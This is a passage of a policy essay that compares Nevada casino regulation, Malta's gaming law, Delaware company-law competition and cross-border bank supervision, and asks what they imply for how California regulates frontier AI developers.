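The Wynn case has the widest gap between the federal and state penalties. Agents working for the casino moved foreign gamblers' money through companies and bank accounts in Latin America and elsewhere, which let the gamblers evade reporting laws. The federal investigation lasted ten years, according to The Nevada Independent's *Wynn forfeits $130 million in settlement with DOJ over foreign customer betting*. The IRS's *Wynn Las Vegas forfeits $130 million* (2024) describes the payment as probably the largest forfeiture by a casino that admitted criminal wrongdoing. Eight months later, the state fined Wynn $5.5 million, about 4% as much, though the comparison is rough because a forfeiture is not strictly a fine. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's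 *Wynn Resorts fined $5.5M for illegal scheme to recruit high-rollers* (2025) reported that one of the five commissioners voted against the fine as too low.

In the MGM case, Scott Sibella, then president of the MGM Grand, let an illegal bookmaker gamble $120,000 in unreported cash in 2017. Nevada gave Sibella a full licence in March 2022 to run another casino, Resorts World, and board members reportedly knew nothing of the federal investigation. The board filed a complaint in April 2024, more than three months after prosecutors announced his plea agreement and about seven years after the offence. The commission revoked his licence that December.

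The state acted more independently in the Resorts World case. In August 2024 the board accused the casino of letting known illegal bookmakers, including Mathew Bowyer, gamble there, and of damaging Nevada's reputation (ABC News, *Nevada gaming regulators accuse Resorts World casino of accommodating illegal gambling*). Federal agents had searched Bowyer's home ten months earlier. Resorts World paid $10.5 million without admitting or denying the allegations. At the hearing, Commissioner Brian Krolicki said the lesson for other casinos was the risk to their reputations, "not the size of the penalty", as The Nevada Independent reported in *Gaming Commission accepts $10.5M settlement* (2025).

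That risk hadn't worried the casinos much. Caesars Palace let Bowyer gamble millions of dollars between 2017 and 2024 even though an anonymous tip had identified him as a bookmaker (Fortune (2025)). *Culpability of Las Vegas Sands in spotlight* (Marquez (2026)) reported that the Venetian's $7.2 million fine in August 2026 was the fourth against a Strip casino company over Bowyer in under two years. The four fines total $34 million. Customers don't seem to have stayed away either. In the year to June 2025, when Resorts World and MGM were fined, Nevada's casinos won $15.6 billion from gamblers, down less than 1% from the year before, though many things affect that total.

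Nevada's dependence on federal investigators predates the 2007 change. Federal prosecutors exposed the Aladdin's hidden owners in 1979. The FBI hid a microphone in a Kansas City basement and learned how gangsters had been stealing from casinos. Nevada's regulators have long been good at acting on such evidence but less good at finding it first. In 2019 they fined Wynn Resorts a record $20 million for failing to investigate its employees' allegations of sexual assault. The board had opened its investigation after the Wall Street Journal published accusations against the company's founder, Steve Wynn.

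The fines since 2025 may have more effect than the earlier ones, because they are larger and closer together, and most of the conduct they punished came before them. On December 2, 2026, the board also backed a rule that would make casinos share information about money laundering (Tupikova (2026), in *Nevada Board Backs Mandatory AML Information Sharing Rule*). The rule could stop gamblers banned by one casino from moving to another, though the commission had yet to adopt it. Less encouragingly, Preston Banks, a former compliance employee at Resorts World, sued the casino in September 2026, alleging that it fired him after he had filed 50 reports of suspicious activity (Tupikova (2026), in *Ex-FinCEN Veteran Sues Resorts World Over Firing After 50 Suspicious Reports*).

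### The charge of capture

Richard Schuetz, a former gambling regulator in California, has accused the Nevada board of being captured by the industry. A column in GGB News, a trade magazine, illustrates the charge with a rule that Nevadans can bet on sports online only after opening an account in person at a casino. The column argues that this protects the largest casinos by making it hard for gamblers to compare prices, and that regulators go along with it because they hope for jobs in the industry. It also blames casinos' donations to the politicians who appoint the regulators.

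The column identifies who benefits and suggests a motive, but it doesn't show what the casinos did to get or keep the rule, so it doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test. The rule also makes it harder to open an account under a false name, because people have to visit in person. It has little to do with money laundering, where the evidence against the board is stronger.

The regulators and the industry know each other well. After the state's complaint, Resorts World appointed an advisory board that included A.G. Burnett, a former chairman of the Gaming Control Board, and Brian Sandoval, a former governor who had chaired the commission. One commissioner did not vote on the casino's fine because she was a friend of Sibella's. The elected sheriff of the county that includes Las Vegas wrote to a federal judge in support of Sibella before his sentencing (Fortune (2024)). These ties don't prove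 capture, and the public would want the commissioner to withdraw. But the two groups are close enough that a case against a casino often involves a regulator's friend or future employer.

Vixio's *MGM Casinos To Pay $7.45m Fine To Avoid Federal AML Charges* reported that Kirk Hendrick, then the board's chairman, responded to the federal MGM settlement by saying that the board had been monitoring the situation and would hold everyone in the industry "to the highest standards". The fines that followed are a better defence of the board than that promise, especially the Resorts World case, which the board brought before the casino had received any federal penalty.

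Concern for reputation may explain Nevada's weaknesses more simply than capture does. A gambler who suspects a rigged slot machine may never come back, so the industry's reputation depends much more on honest games than on where a rich gambler's money came from. A regulator motivated by reputation would be strict about the games and slower to act on money laundering, which is roughly Nevada's record. The board reviews about 2,000 new and modified gambling devices a year and audits the largest casinos every two or three years.

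### Malta

Malta also depends on gambling and on a reputation for regulating it, but it has used its law to protect companies from foreign customers' claims. It licenses many of Europe's online gambling companies, which mainly serve customers in other countries. Courts in Austria and Germany have ordered some of these companies to refund gamblers' losses because the companies had no local licence. A gambler who wins such a case often has to collect the money in Malta, where the company keeps its assets.

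In June 2023 Malta added Article 56A, widely known as Bill 55, to its Gaming Act. It requires Maltese courts to refuse to enforce a foreign judgment against a licensed company if the judgment would undermine the legality of gambling services that Maltese law allows. The government argued that the article only codified existing public policy and defended companies' right to sell across the European Union.

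The European Commission opened infringement proceedings against Malta in June 2025, two years after the law passed. EU rules require each member state's courts to enforce civil judgments from the others, with few exceptions, and the Commission considers Malta's exception too wide. In January 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in an Austrian gambler's case against the directors of a Maltese company, that gamblers can generally rely on the law of the country where they live. The ruling helps gamblers win in their home courts, but it didn't settle whether Malta may refuse to enforce the judgments.

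Nevada and Malta want to impress different people. Nevada's customers travel to the state, and it needs them to return. Malta has to persuade companies to take out its licences, and a law that shields them from having to pay refunds makes a licence more attractive. A host can therefore care a great deal about its reputation with firms and still regulate them weakly.

California could in theory partly copy Malta. The US Constitution generally requires it to enforce judgments from other American states, but its own law largely determines whether it enforces judgments from other countries. A legislature worried about losing developers could make it harder for people abroad to collect damages from them.

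### Whether the argument fits AI developers

People who buy AI services can judge some failures but not others. A company that uses a model to write software soon notices if the code doesn't work. It can't tell whether the developer properly tested the model's ability to help build a biological weapon, or what an unreleased model did during an internal test. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni used the term credence goods for products whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them, and a frontier model's safety against rare disasters fits this description.

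Reputation should therefore make developers careful about errors and leaks that customers notice, but do much less to reduce catastrophic risks, just as it did more to keep slot machines honest than to prevent money laundering. SB 53 helps a little with catastrophic risks by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks. But a framework is mainly a set of promises, and few buyers could check whether a company keeps them. Investors are not much better able to check, and the most they can lose is their investment, which could be far less than the harm from a disaster.

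A scandal at one AI developer probably hurts the others. Voters' hostility to data centres in the November 2026 ballot measures suggests that public anger spreads beyond the company that caused it. But a scandal can also help competitors, because a business that loses trust in OpenAI can quickly switch to Anthropic. Until casinos opened in New Jersey in 1978, Nevada's regulators oversaw every legal casino in the country and could protect the industry's reputation by themselves. California can't do the same for AI, because a disaster involving a DeepSeek or Alibaba model would damage the state's developers however strictly it regulated them.

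The threat from a larger government is also less clear for AI companies. Nevada's casinos feared that Washington would shut them down, while some AI companies' leaders and investors are paying for a campaign to have Congress override state laws with lighter federal ones.

No American law makes frontier developers prove that they are suitable before they train a model. SB 53 requires neither a licence nor an official review of a developer's owners or executives. Altman's 2023 proposal for a federal licensing agency would have come closer to such a requirement, but Congress never adopted it. Since 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. Chinese officials mainly examine the service, whereas Nevada investigates both a casino's machines and the people behind it.

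A character test would miss much of the danger from AI, because an honest company can build a dangerous model by mistake. It would also give officials wide discretion, which they could use against a developer whose politics they disliked. Testing a frontier model is also much harder than testing a slot machine, which only has to pay out at known odds.

Other parts of Nevada's system could work without a character test. A state could license developers for a year at a time, so that a company with a bad record had to show why it should continue. It could charge them for examining their models. It could also appoint a supervisor after a serious breach, as Nevada's commission did at the Aladdin. That would let the state act against a developer's managers without switching off a product that thousands of businesses use, but the supervisor would have to persuade the company's researchers not to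 leave for a competitor.

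## The race to the bottom: what Delaware company law shows

Malta's shield against foreign judgments gives gambling companies a reason to take out Maltese licences, and gives other governments that want those companies a reason to offer similar protection. Such competition becomes a race to the bottom if it leaves every jurisdiction with weaker rules than it would choose alone.

Suppose two states each collect $100 million a year from an industry, and a strict rule saves each state's residents $60 million of harm. While both keep the rule, each gains $160 million. If one drops it and attracts $80 million of the other's revenue, its gain rises to $180 million, while the strict state's falls to $80 million, made up of $20 million in revenue and $60 million in avoided harm. The strict state can do better by dropping the rule too. Each state then gains $100 million, $60 million less than when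 both kept the rule.

A state gains from dropping the rule only if

m > v

where m is the revenue that would move and v is the value of the rule to the state's own residents. If only $40 million would move, neither state would drop the rule. A race therefore needs firms that can move easily and governments that want them. It is also much more likely if the people harmed have no say in the host jurisdiction, because v leaves out their losses. If nine-tenths of the harm in the example fell on outsiders, v would be $6 million, and $7 million of mobile revenue would be enough to start the race.

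### Why Delaware is the standard test

Delaware company law meets these conditions unusually well. A company can change which state's law governs its directors' duties by moving its charter, without moving any employees. Delaware has only about a million residents, so most of the shareholders who would lose from a bad Delaware law live elsewhere.

The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* counts over two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, among the state's 2.29 million business entities. Corporations pay the state a yearly franchise tax, and other kinds of business pay a similar charge. These payments supplied 26.6% of the state's net revenue in the year to June 2026, according to Justin Fox's Newsday column *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026). Spotlight Delaware (2026), a local news site, puts the share at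 about a third when filing fees are included. The money helps Delaware do without a sales tax.

No single company contributes much to this revenue, because Delaware caps a company's annual payment at $250,000. If every Fortune 500 company chartered in Delaware left, the state would lose at most about $85 million a year, or 4% of that revenue. The larger danger is that lawyers and investors would stop treating Delaware as the default choice for new companies.

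### Managers, investors and Washington

William Cary, a former chairman of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission, began the modern debate with *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974). He argued that managers usually decide where a company incorporates, so a state that wants charters has to please them. In his view, Delaware had done this by letting managers profit at shareholders' expense, and other states had copied it to keep their own companies. Cary wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

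Ralph Winter, a law professor, replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that if a state's law lets managers take $5 of every $100 a company is worth, investors will pay only $95 for each $100. The company then raises less money, and a rival can buy it cheaply and dismiss the managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs should therefore choose a state whose law protects investors, so competition between states should improve the law. Later writers called this a race to the top.

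Winter's argument is strongest when a company first sells shares, because founders who choose a state whose law is bad for investors get a lower price. If managers move the charter to such a state ten years later, existing shareholders bear the loss. They usually have a vote, but managers decide what to propose and when.

State law can also make hostile takeovers harder, which weakens the threat that is supposed to discipline managers. In *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002) found that states with more anti-takeover laws were better at keeping local companies and attracting others. California had none and did poorly. Massachusetts, Ohio and Pennsylvania passed extreme versions that reduced the value of local companies' shares, yet they did not lose charters as a result.

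Roberta Romano, in *Law as a Product* (1985), explained why companies trust Delaware to keep its law acceptable to them. The state relies so heavily on franchise taxes that it would hurt itself by turning against the companies that pay them. In a passage Fox quotes, she wrote that this dependence "precommits the state to not welching on its corporate customers". This commitment is to companies, and it helps shareholders only if companies choose the law that shareholders want, which Cary and Winter disagreed about. California's dependence on tax from stock pay may likewise reassure AI developers that the state will not ruin them, without reassuring the people their models might harm.

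Texas has made no comparable pledge, because charters bring it almost no revenue. In November 2026 its voters replaced all three judges whom Governor Greg Abbott had appointed to the appeals court for business cases. They also elected a Democratic governor, who will choose the judges of the state's new business court in 2028. Companies that moved to Texas expecting courts friendly to management may not get them. Fox predicts that Delaware will benefit, but this has yet to be confirmed.

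Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar doubted that there was much of a race. In *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (2002), they argued that states other than Delaware earned too little from charters to make a serious effort to win them. Most companies that did not choose Delaware stayed incorporated in the state where they had their headquarters. Kahan and Kamar's claim is weaker now that Texas and Nevada have changed their laws and courts to attract companies, though Texas's lack of revenue from charters suggests that its motives are partly political.

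*Delaware's Competition* (Roe 2003) argues that Delaware's main rival is the federal government. Congress takes over important issues or threatens to, and Delaware's lawmakers know that a serious mistake could cost them their authority. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, for example, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set rules for the boards of listed companies wherever they were chartered. Nevada's casinos faced a similar threat in the 1950s. The threat of federal intervention restrains a lax state only if Congress wants stricter rules, and it is uncertain whether Congress wants them for AI.

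### Whether Delaware companies were worth more

If Winter was right that Delaware won the competition by protecting investors, investors should pay more for a Delaware company than for a similar company elsewhere. Daines (2001) tested this in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?* using Tobin's Q, which he measured as a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. After adjusting for size, industry, profitability and other differences, he found that Delaware companies were worth about 5% more between 1981 and 1996. They were also more likely to receive takeover bids.

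The advantage varied widely from year to year. It was 12% in 1986 and 5% in 1987, then 4% in 1991 and 12% in 1992, and the two lower figures were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Bebchuk and colleagues point out that Delaware law changed far too little to explain such jumps.

*The Disappearing Delaware Effect* (Subramanian, 2004) refined the method and extended it to 2002. Small Delaware companies were worth more than small companies elsewhere from 1991 to 1996, but not afterwards. Larger companies, which made up 98% of the sample by size, showed no advantage in any year. The average benefit in the early 1990s was therefore roughly a tenth of Daines's estimate. An earlier draft (Subramanian, 2002) put it at 2–3%.

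Subramanian suggested several reasons why the advantage faded. Delaware's courts had become more willing to let a board refuse any hostile bid, which made the state's law more like that of other states. Managers were also receiving more of their pay in stock, so they stood to profit from a takeover and had less reason to resist one. The companies that went public in the 1980s may also have been unusual. Bebchuk and colleagues doubted that the court decisions explained the change, because Delaware had largely settled that question several years before the advantage disappeared.

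They also raised the more basic objection that if moving to Delaware really added 5% to a company's value, it was hard to see why so many companies had not moved. Those that stayed away must have differed in some other respect, perhaps the quality of their managers, and that difference could explain the gap in value. The same problem affects a later finding. Companies with a controlling shareholder were worth about 4% less between 1996 and 2001 if they had Delaware charters, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Is There a Delaware Effect for Controlled Firms?* (2018).

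Even a reliable advantage would not prove that competition helps investors, because Delaware could be the best of 50 states while competition made all 50 worse. Similarly, showing that California regulates AI more strictly than Texas would not show that either state is strict enough.

The share of American public companies incorporated in Delaware rose from about 35% in 1980 to almost 60% in 2010. In *Explaining Delaware's Dominance*, Eldar and Magnolfi (2026) attribute virtually all of the increase to takeovers and to the growth of institutional investors, such as pension and mutual funds. Companies with more institutional shareholders were more likely to choose Delaware when they went public. Eldar and Magnolfi argue that these investors value expert judges who can adapt flexible standards to new kinds of deal, while founders who control their companies often prefer fixed rules that limit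 the role of judges.

This partly supports Winter, because large investors apparently do influence the choice of law. Cary's account fits better when one person controls the company and the other shareholders cannot stop a move.

### Tesla's pay dispute and SB 21

Delaware's recent troubles began with a ruling for shareholders. On January 30, 2024, Kathaleen McCormick, head of the state's specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, cancelled Tesla's $56 billion pay award to Elon Musk. She found that Musk controlled the company in this matter with only 21.9% of its shares, and that most of the directors were not independent of him. Tesla moved its charter to Texas that June with shareholders' approval. Shareholders also voted for the pay award again, but McCormick refused in December to change her decision.

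In early 2025 Meta disclosed that it might leave too. Governor Matt Meyer, who had just taken office, appointed a panel of experts to draft a new law and fast-tracked it, as Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Seals Musk-Induced Corporate Law Power Shift* (2026) recounts. The legislature passed the resulting bill, Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), in March. It mainly concerns deals in which a controlling shareholder has a personal interest, such as when the shareholder sells an asset to the company.

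| | Courts' approach before | SB 21 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most deals with a controlling shareholder | Close review by a judge, unless independent directors and the other shareholders both approved | Approval by either group protects the deal |
| Deals that take the company private | Both approvals, with the shareholder vote a condition from the outset | Both approvals, but the company can add the condition later |
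| Control with less than half the votes | Depended on actual influence | At least a third of the votes, plus power over management |
| Earlier deals | Not applicable | Covered, unless a case was pending by February 17, 2025 |

Under the new definition, Musk's 21.9% stake would have been too small to make him a controlling shareholder. SB 21 also strengthened the presumption that directors are independent, and it limited shareholders' access to company records, which shareholders often use to find out whether they have grounds to sue.

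A shareholder named Rutledge challenged SB 21 in a case against Clearway Energy, alleging that the company had overpaid its majority shareholder for an asset. A committee of disinterested directors had approved the purchase, which could defeat his claim under SB 21 even though the other shareholders had not voted on it. The Court of Chancery asked the Delaware Supreme Court whether the legislature could restrict judges' remedies in this way, and whether it could do so for past deals.

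On February 27, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously answered yes to both questions in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. It reasoned that the Court of Chancery could still hear claims like Rutledge's and decide whether a company had met the conditions for protection. Rutledge could still sue, but under rules less favourable to him. According to *Open for Business*, a law firm summary by Bell, Kristy and colleagues, the court saw his interest as an expectation that the law would stay the same, which the state's constitution does not protect.

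The Delaware Supreme Court had already restored Musk's pay in December 2025. It held that cancelling the award was the wrong remedy, and left McCormick's other findings alone. Tesla remained incorporated in Texas.

### Who has left since

From January 2024 to the start of July 2026, 33 public companies worth at least $250 million moved their charters out of Delaware and five moved in, according to *DExit Trends*, a running count by the consulting firm Analysis Group. The 33 that left equal about 1% of American listed companies of that size. At $250,000 each, their departures would cost Delaware at most $8.25 million a year.

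Companies kept leaving Delaware after SB 21. Twelve of the 33 companies left in the first half of 2026, seven for Texas and five for Nevada. The largest was Dell, worth $258 billion. No one can say how many more would have left without the law.

The law firm Foley found that most of the companies that proposed leaving Delaware between January 2024 and March 2026 were technology companies led by founders or controlled by one shareholder. That pattern may be weakening. In Analysis Group's list for the first half of 2026, a single shareholder held more than a third of the votes at only six of the twelve companies. ArcBest, a trucking company whose largest shareholder had 15%, won approval with 63% of the votes. Investors sometimes refuse. The aircraft maker Archer Aviation got only 31% for a move to Texas.

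Some companies may leave Delaware to save money. Benjamin Edwards and Carliss Chatman point out that a company owes franchise tax every year it keeps its Delaware charter (Legal Theory Blog, *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars*, 2026). At an 8% discount rate, paying $250,000 a year forever is equivalent to paying about $3.1 million today. That amount is trivial for Dell but might matter to a small public company. A departure is therefore not always evidence that managers want weaker law.

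Estimates of Delaware's share of new public companies conflict. Analysis Group's data put it at 77% of initial public offerings in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. *DExit* (Jenkins, 2026) cites an investment bank's count of just under 62% for 2025, with nearly 17% for Nevada. Analysis Group leaves out small companies and those incorporated abroad, which probably accounts for much of the difference. By market value, Delaware's share in the first half of 2026 was only 7%, because SpaceX, the parent of xAI, went public with a Texas charter. Anthropic, a Delaware company, held a larger offering in November, after the period covered by that figure.

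The number of Delaware entities rose by about 130,000 in 2025, which state officials cite as a sign of health. Most of the new ones were limited liability companies, a simpler form that many small businesses use, so the total shows little about large companies. Revenue is a better guide to the state's dependence on the incorporation industry, and it has nearly stopped growing. DEFAC (2026), the council that prepares Delaware's official forecasts, expected the corporate franchise tax to bring in $1.338 billion in the year to June 2026, only 1% more than the year before. A former state finance secretary called two nearly flat years during a strong stock market "totally unprecedented". Governor Meyer had recently dismissed a member of the council who questioned the lack of data on the industry.

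### Did Delaware give way or correct its courts?

Spotlight Delaware reported that supporters called SB 21 a "course correction" that would restore the law of about a decade earlier. They had a reasonable case, because lawyers found it hard to predict when a judge would treat a minority shareholder as controlling a company. In 2024 the state Supreme Court had also extended strict review to more kinds of deal, and only the legislature could quickly reverse a ruling by the state's highest court. Delaware's legislature has overruled judges before. In the 1980s, after a decision that alarmed directors and their insurers, it let companies exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness.

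The timing suggests that Delaware was responding to the threat of exit. Meyer acted after Meta's disclosure, and many supporters said SB 21 was needed to keep executives from leaving. After *Rutledge*, Meyer defended the law by citing the number of companies with their legal home in Delaware, which measures whether companies like the law. Critics, including law professors and lawyers for pension funds, called it a "billionaires bill". Charles Elson, a retired University of Delaware professor, said of the Supreme Court's decision that "the court blinked", but Lawrence Hamermesh, a law professor who helped draft SB 21, did not think the case was hard.

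Both accounts can be true. Delaware may have had good reasons to clarify its law, but it probably would not have acted so fast, or applied the changes to past deals, if large companies had not been talking about leaving. The *Rutledge* decision adds little evidence either way, because a court can uphold a law it considers unwise.

An earlier episode suggests that Delaware could have waited. In 2014 its Supreme Court allowed companies to charge their legal costs to shareholders who sued and lost. The legislature banned the practice a year later, and critics predicted that companies would leave. Jens Frankenreiter's *What the Past Can Teach Us About SB 21*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains that they did not. Companies in other states also stopped adopting such rules, perhaps because law firms changed their standard advice. But few companies had much at stake in that dispute, whereas SB 21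 affected the personal fortunes of founders who could move their companies. Texas and Nevada were also competing harder by then.

Delaware changed its law through SB 21 after losing only a handful of large companies, each worth at most $250,000 a year to the state. Meta, a frontier AI developer, helped bring about the bill with a disclosure and still has its Delaware charter. An AI developer could likewise get weaker rules from California without leaving.

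### Shareholders and people exposed to AI risk

Shareholders can protect themselves from bad company law by paying less for the shares, voting against a move to another state, or selling. Most people exposed to the risks of frontier AI can do none of these things. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients have no contract with the developer and no shares to sell.

This removes the safeguard Winter relied on, and pressure from investors may even push companies toward lax states. Suppose a strict testing law costs a developer $200 million a year and prevents $1 billion of expected harm to outsiders. If courts would make the developer pay for only $50 million of that harm, its shareholders gain $150 million a year by escaping the law. Informed investors would then pay more for the company if it moved to a lax state. The pressure for weak safety rules therefore grows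 as investors get better at making managers serve shareholders.

A developer that expected to be held liable for the whole $1 billion would have good reason to test its models even if the law didn't require it. But victims may be unable to prove which model caused the harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than the developer is worth. Insurers and cautious customers would partly make up for these limits by pressing developers to test, mainly for risks they can measure.

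The comparison with Delaware is more encouraging on mobility, because a developer cannot escape SB 53, California's frontier AI law, just by moving its charter to another state. The revenue that would move (m) should therefore be much smaller for a safety rule than for a rule of company law. Californians would also suffer some of the harm from unsafe AI and can vote for protection, while most shareholders of Delaware companies cannot vote in Delaware.

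Environmental law is closer to AI safety than company law is, because pollution, like unsafe AI, can harm people who have no contract with the firm responsible. Richard Revesz, a law professor, argued in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992) that competition between states for factories need not produce weak standards, because residents will weigh their health against the jobs. His argument excludes pollution that crosses state lines. Much of the harm people fear from frontier AI would cross them, so his argument covers only part of the problem.

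A race would therefore do more harm without a market safeguard, but it is less likely to start because moving is difficult. Developers seem unlikely to leave California en masse. A more realistic danger is that the state will repeatedly make small concessions to developers that talk about leaving. People harmed by those concessions would have fewer ways to respond than Delaware's shareholders had.

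### What states have offered AI developers

Some states have already offered AI companies relief from their rules. A 2024 Utah law lets the state's AI office agree to reduce penalties or suspend requirements while a company tests a product. Texas passed a broader AI law in 2025 with a similar programme that lets approved companies test a system for up to 36 months without complying with some state rules. Montana's Right to Compute Act, also from 2025, limits the state's power to restrict the private use of computing resources.

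These laws are partly an attempt to attract business, but they are weak evidence of a race over frontier safety. The testing programmes are most useful to companies in regulated fields, such as a startup with a mental health chatbot. Texas cannot suspend California's requirements, so its programme does little for a large developer that still has to comply with SB 53. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, the opposite of what would happen in a race to the bottom, although both states have less to lose than California if developers leave.

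Texas's company law offers firms more substantial benefits. Its 2025 amendments reduced the risk of lawsuits against directors and gave their business decisions more protection from judges. A frontier developer that moved its charter from Delaware to Texas could gain protection from its own shareholders, but the move would not protect it from SB 53.

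## Harm that falls on outsiders: what finance hubs show

California would have a reason to regulate its AI developers too lightly even if no other state competed for them. It collects the taxes and its residents hold many of the jobs, while much of the harm from a dangerous model could spill over to people elsewhere (a spillover). Even an honest, well-informed government can give outsiders too little protection, because it answers only to its own voters.

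Leaving aside reputation and legal costs, the host's condition for enforcement becomes

A > (x × T) / s

where A is the harm avoided, s is the residents' share of it, and x × T is the expected loss from the firm's departure, which was $100 million in the earlier example. If all the harm fell on Californians, the state would enforce to prevent anything above that amount. If the harm were spread evenly across the United States, it would have to exceed about $830 million before California gained from acting.

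Finance is a good test of this argument because a few hubs host most of the world's largest banks, and people far away can lose money when one of those banks fails.

### Two supervisors for the same banks

The best figures come from small American banks. A state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking department and to a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). If the bank fails, the FDIC repays insured depositors from a national fund, so much of the cost falls outside the state. But the state may lose jobs and a local lender if a supervisor is too harsh.

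State and federal supervisors are normally difficult to compare because banks choose their charters, and risky banks may choose lenient supervisors. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem by using a rotation that followed a 1994 law. State and federal examiners take turns examining the same bank, every 12 months or every 18 for the smallest, and the bank's condition does not determine whose turn it is. Both apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5. Any consistent difference in the ratings should therefore come from the examiners.

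Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades to banks' ratings and state examiners made 38%. Federal examiners also made 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap between federal and state examiners was widest in the rating for a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion.

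Banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits when federal examiners supervised them. Their lending grew at the same rate whoever the supervisor was, so the stricter supervision does not seem to have hurt borrowers, at least in the short run. Some banks began adjusting their accounts in the six months before federal examiners were due, which suggests that they knew which examiners were tougher.

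States whose examiners were more lenient than federal ones also had more bank failures, and their banks had repaid less of the bailout money they received in the 2008 crisis. When the gap between a bank's federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider, the bank was 40% more likely to get into serious trouble later. Agarwal and colleagues accept that this does not prove leniency caused the trouble, since lenient supervisors weren't assigned to states at random. The study also can't show that federal examiners applied the right level of strictness, because the right number of bank failures is above zero.

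The local economy explained more of the leniency than any other factor. When a state's unemployment rose by one standard deviation, the gap between state and federal ratings widened by about 50%. A similar fall in house-price growth widened it by about 20%. State examiners were therefore most lenient when banks were most likely to be in trouble. Poorly trained or less capable staff explained a smaller part of the gap. State examiners were also more lenient with larger banks. These banks employ more people and can more easily switch to a federal charter, but they are also harder to understand and pay higher fees.

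The study found no support for the "revolving door", the idea that examiners go easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. In the lenient states, fewer examiners moved to jobs in private finance. A 2012 draft by Agarwal and colleagues had said that regulatory capture could explain some of the differences between states, but the abstract of the published *Inconsistent Regulators* reports no support for self-interest as an explanation. This finding is less secure than the gap in ratings. The study took examiners' later careers from online CVs and used the same figures to measure their ability, so a state with many departures could have had examiners who were both better and more tempted to go easy on banks.

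Other researchers have built on the main result. *Supervising Failing banks* (2026), for example, uses the rotation to study the 2008 crisis and starts from the finding that state examiners are more lenient. The banks in the original study were far smaller than an AI developer, with average assets of around $100 million to $160 million in 1996. Still, that study comes unusually close to an experiment, and it suggests that concern for local jobs can weaken supervision even without corruption. It also fits Peltzman's prediction that regulators favour producers in slumps.

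### Iceland: gains at home, losses abroad

A supervisor with a weak bank has to choose between closing it now and letting it gamble on a recovery. Shareholders receive most of the gain if the bank recovers, while depositors and the wider economy bear most of the loss if it doesn't. The supervisor's choice should therefore depend on where each of these groups lives. Beck, Todorov and Wagner (2014), in *Supervising Cross-Border Banks*, turned this into a model. A supervisor who counts only domestic gains and losses closes the bank when its chance of success falls below

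[a × d + b × (1 − d) + h × c] / [a × d + b × (R − d) + h × c]

- d is the share of the bank's funding that comes from deposits and other debt, and shareholders supply the rest.
- R is what each dollar invested pays if the bank succeeds.
- c is the damage to the wider economy if it fails.
- a, b and h are the domestic shares of the deposits, the shares and the damage.

The table uses the values from the paper's example, with d at 0.9, R at 1.085 and c at 0.5. The last row applies the same formula to a more extreme bank.

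| Bank | Chance of failure at which the supervisor closes it |
| --- | --- |
| Entirely domestic | 5.4% |
| Half of shareholders foreign | 2.8% |
| Half of assets foreign | 6.4% |
| Half of deposits foreign | 7.5% |
| 80% of deposits and assets foreign, all shareholders domestic | 18.3% |

Foreign shareholders make a bank's supervisor stricter, because the supervisor's country receives less of the gain if the bank recovers. Foreign depositors and borrowers make the supervisor more lenient.

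Beck and colleagues tested the prediction on government interventions in 55 banks across 15 countries between 2007 and 2009. They measured each bank's condition by the price of insuring its debt three days before the intervention. Supervisors let a bank become weaker before intervening if more of its deposits and assets were foreign, and intervened sooner if more of its shareholders were foreign. Both results fit the theory, though the sample is small and comes from a single crisis.

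Iceland's banks were close to the worst case in the model. They held large foreign deposits and assets, and almost all their shareholders were Icelandic. One of them, Landsbanki, offered online savings accounts called Icesave in Britain from 2006 and in the Netherlands from 2008. Because it used branches rather than separate local companies, Iceland's supervisor was responsible for the bank's soundness. The British and Dutch authorities had little information about the bank and even less power to intervene.

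Landsbanki failed in October 2008, owing money to more than 300,000 Icesave customers, about as many people as lived in Iceland. The Icelandic government moved domestic deposits into a new bank and left foreign deposits in the failed one. Britain and the Netherlands repaid most of the savers and asked Iceland for about €4 billion. Icelandic voters rejected repayment terms in two referendums, and in January 2013 the court of the European Free Trade Association ruled that Iceland had not broken its deposit insurance obligations.

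Landsbanki's remaining assets eventually covered the depositors' claims, so the final loss abroad was much smaller than it seemed in 2008, but foreign taxpayers bore the risk for years. Harm to foreigners can't fully explain why Iceland acted so late, since its supervisor was weak and Icelanders themselves suffered a severe recession.

An AI developer in California resembles Landsbanki in that its customers and possible victims live all over the world. Its investors do too, which in this model should make the state stricter. But California gains from a developer mainly through the taxes its employees pay, and most of them live in the state.

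### London: light rules for the sake of competitiveness

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised London's banks before the 2008 crisis. The law that gave it its powers also required it to consider Britain's competitive position. Ministers wanted the FSA to be undemanding, and in 2005 Gordon Brown, then in charge of the Treasury, promised business leaders "not just a light touch but a limited touch".

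In *The Failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), the FSA attributed its weak supervision partly to a mistaken belief that the financial system was stable, and partly to political pressure for a light touch that would protect London's position. Its chairman, Adair Turner, thought that any proposal for tougher supervision before the crisis would have met complaints that it would damage London's competitiveness. The FSA had an interest in blaming politicians for its own failure, but the wording of the law and the ministers' speeches support its claim of political pressure.

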